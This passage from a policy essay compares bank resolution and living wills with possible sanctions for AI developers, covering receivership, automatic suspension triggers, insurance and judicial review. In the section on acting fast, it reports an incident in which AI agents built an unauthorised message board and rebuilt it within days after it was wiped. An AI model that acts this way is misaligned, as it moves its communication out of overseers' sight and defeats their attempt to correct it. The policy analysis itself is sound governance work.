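After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries required large banks to write living wills, plans for how the bank could fail without a public rescue. Regulators also gained stronger powers of resolution, a legal procedure for taking over or winding up a failing company while its essential services continue. The table lists the main steps for a large bank and what might replace them for an AI developer.

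| Step | Large bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The bank identifies its essential services and issues debt that can absorb losses | The developer identifies its essential customers and stores its model weights and operating instructions with a third party |
| Take control | The authority replaces the managers, often over a weekend | A court-appointed receiver replaces the managers |
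| Assign the losses | The authority cancels old shares and turns some debt into new shares | The owners lose some or all of their shares |
| Keep services going | Customers keep access to payments and deposits | Existing models keep running on the same computers |
| Finish | The authority sells, restructures or closes the bank | The receiver sells the company, or moves its customers to rivals and closes it |

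American regulators can also restrict a bank whose plan is inadequate. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up new foreign banking businesses or buying non-bank companies until it improved its living will, which took about four months. An AI regulator could similarly stop a developer from taking on more essential customers until it had a workable plan. The developer would then have less to gain from making itself hard to replace.

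The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, evaluated the banking reforms in 2021 and found that large banks were better able to absorb losses. Investors had long lent to these banks at lower rates because they expected governments to rescue them. This discount had shrunk but not disappeared, which suggests that investors found the threat of losses more believable than before. The evaluation also found that some obstacles to resolution remained and that governments had continued to support failing banks.

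### What happened when banks failed in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. American law insured only $250,000 per customer, which left more than 90 percent of the bank's deposits uninsured. Large depositors should have expected to wait for some of their money and perhaps lose part of it. Two days after closing the bank, the authorities guaranteed every deposit because they feared runs on other banks, but they did not protect the bank's shareholders.

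A week later Credit Suisse was close to collapse. The Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution that would have cancelled its shares and turned bonds into new shares, but they decided this was too risky. They instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion Swiss francs, with public guarantees and central bank loans. The regulator also cancelled about 16 billion francs of the bank's bonds. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but in this case they received the 3 billion. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the cancellation unlawful, and the regulator said it would appeal.

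These cases show that officials may not follow a plan just because it exists. When the damage seemed large enough, they chose whatever looked safest at the time. But they did not spare shareholders. UBS paid 0.76 francs for each Credit Suisse share, which had closed at 1.86 francs two days earlier. A government can therefore rescue a company's customers and still impose a severe loss on its shareholders.

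This is less reassuring for AI regulation because both banks were failing, so their shares were already losing most of their value. A developer that had hidden a test result might still be worth $965 billion, and the government would have to deliberately take that value from its owners.

### Could a receiver run an AI developer?

A receiver would find it easier to keep existing models running than to build new ones. Model weights are computer files, so they would remain if staff left. The receiver would need computers, engineers to maintain the service, and security staff to protect the weights. Bonuses could help keep the most important staff.

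Jhallard doubts that a government could take over a developer without losing much of its value. Much of what researchers know is not written down, many of them are already rich, and California law lets them join a competitor freely. They might work more slowly at first, then begin to leave. Investors and customers would follow, and the government would end up controlling a company that had fallen behind. This could change if AI systems automate most of the research, because a company that depends on 15 executives would be easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers.

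That argument is stronger against nationalisation than against using a receiver as a sanction. A government needs the researchers to stay if it wants the next leading model, but to punish the owners it only needs the current models to keep working until customers can move. If the researchers joined domestic rivals, the owners' stakes would lose value but the country would keep most of the expertise.

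The law is less ready than the technology. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* says that courts have not settled how to treat model weights, datasets and AI licences in bankruptcy. The 2025 insolvency of Builder.ai's parent company, the first prominent AI insolvency of recent years, was mostly about alleged fraud and did little to answer the question. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) adds that a company's AI may include licensed parts or depend on other companies' computers, so what the company owns can be unclear. A receiver who took control but lost a necessary licence could not keep the service running. A living will would have to settle these rights in advance.

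A receiver would also need authority to refuse a sale, because the highest bidder for a powerful model might be unable to protect it from theft. If the model itself were dangerous, keeping it running would defeat the purpose of the sanction.

### Tying the government's hands

Lawmakers can make it harder for the government to back down, rather than making punishment less damaging to impose. One method is an automatic trigger. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices fall by a preset amount. American exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 percent and close for the day if it falls by 20 percent. This works because everyone can see how far the index has fallen and the stop is short.

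An AI law could likewise suspend any model released without a required outside test. If suspension depended on a finding of "unreasonable risk", officials would have room to avoid it. The same would be true if it depended on a conviction, since prosecutors can choose another charge, as they did with banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues also say that any power to stop an AI system should be used or tested under independent observation, because until then there is no evidence that it works.

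What happens if officials do nothing matters just as much. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, would require a government evaluation before a model's release. But Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same title, points out that the evaluator could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse releases that fail testing.

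Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could easily outlast an agency with too few staff. If the law instead prohibited release until the agency approved the model, the agency could block the release without making a difficult decision. But the staff shortage could also keep a safe model off the market for months.

An independent regulator may be more willing to punish, because it is not responsible for the army or the economy. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals, so legal independence may not protect a regulator that defies the president. Khan also warns that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is open to influence from the companies with the most technical expertise.

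An expiry date can weaken a regulator too. The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes binding a handful of large developers to federal standards that would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed them. The deadline would give Congress a reason to correct mistakes. But as the known end date approached, a developer might expect the law to expire before a case against it finished, which would weaken the threat of sanctions, as in the chain-store paradox.

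Private lawsuits let victims seek damages even if ministers want to be lenient. But they usually begin only after someone has been harmed, and a developer cannot pay more than it is worth. Congress can also block such suits, as it did in 2005 for many claims against gun makers. Compulsory insurance could take effect earlier, because an insurer can inspect a developer and refuse to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* favours a single specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally one owned by the companies it insures. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others, but might also be tempted to exclude a competitor.

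### Acting fast or asking a judge first

The more tightly a law binds the government to act, the more damage a mistake can do. Supporters of emergency powers want an official to be able to stop a dangerous model at once, but Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval first.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident supports the case for acting quickly. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. When OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. A court process lasting weeks could be too slow for such a problem.

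The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which one court found unlawful retaliation, supports the case for involving judges. If officials can stop a model without persuading anyone else, they can use that power against a critic.

A rough calculation can compare the risk of mistaken orders with the risk of delay. Suppose 30 percent of emergency orders are mistaken, each mistaken order costs the country $5 billion, and a judge who had to approve orders first would reject two-thirds of the mistaken ones. Requiring approval would then save an average of $1 billion per order. But in the other 70 percent of cases, a dangerous model would keep running while the judge decided. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the judge took a week, waiting would be worse once the model's chance of causing a disaster that week exceeded one in 700. If the judge took a day, the weekly chance would have to exceed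 about one in 100.

There is a case for letting an official stop a model immediately when the danger is urgent, with a judge reviewing the order within days. Punishing a past violation is not urgent enough to justify skipping the judge. If a developer hid a test result last year and has since fixed the model, a court can hear the case before anyone imposes an equity fine or appoints a receiver.

Judicial review can strengthen deterrence. In the earlier example, a developer out of favour had a 10 percent chance of losing its $100 billion licence if it broke a rule and a 9 percent chance if it complied. If judges blocked most of the unjustified orders, those chances might fall to 8 percent and 1 percent. The developer would be less likely to lose its licence in either case, but complying would now reduce its expected loss by $7 billion instead of $1 billion, so it would no longer break the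 rule to gain $2 billion.

Congress could also require the government to compensate a developer if a court later found that an order had no legal basis. A developer with revenue of $70 billion a year would lose about $2.7 billion in revenue if all its models were shut down for two weeks. Compensation would make political misuse more expensive without adding to the cost of punishing a proven violation. But it might also make officials hesitate when the evidence was strong but incomplete, as it often is when a model first appears dangerous.
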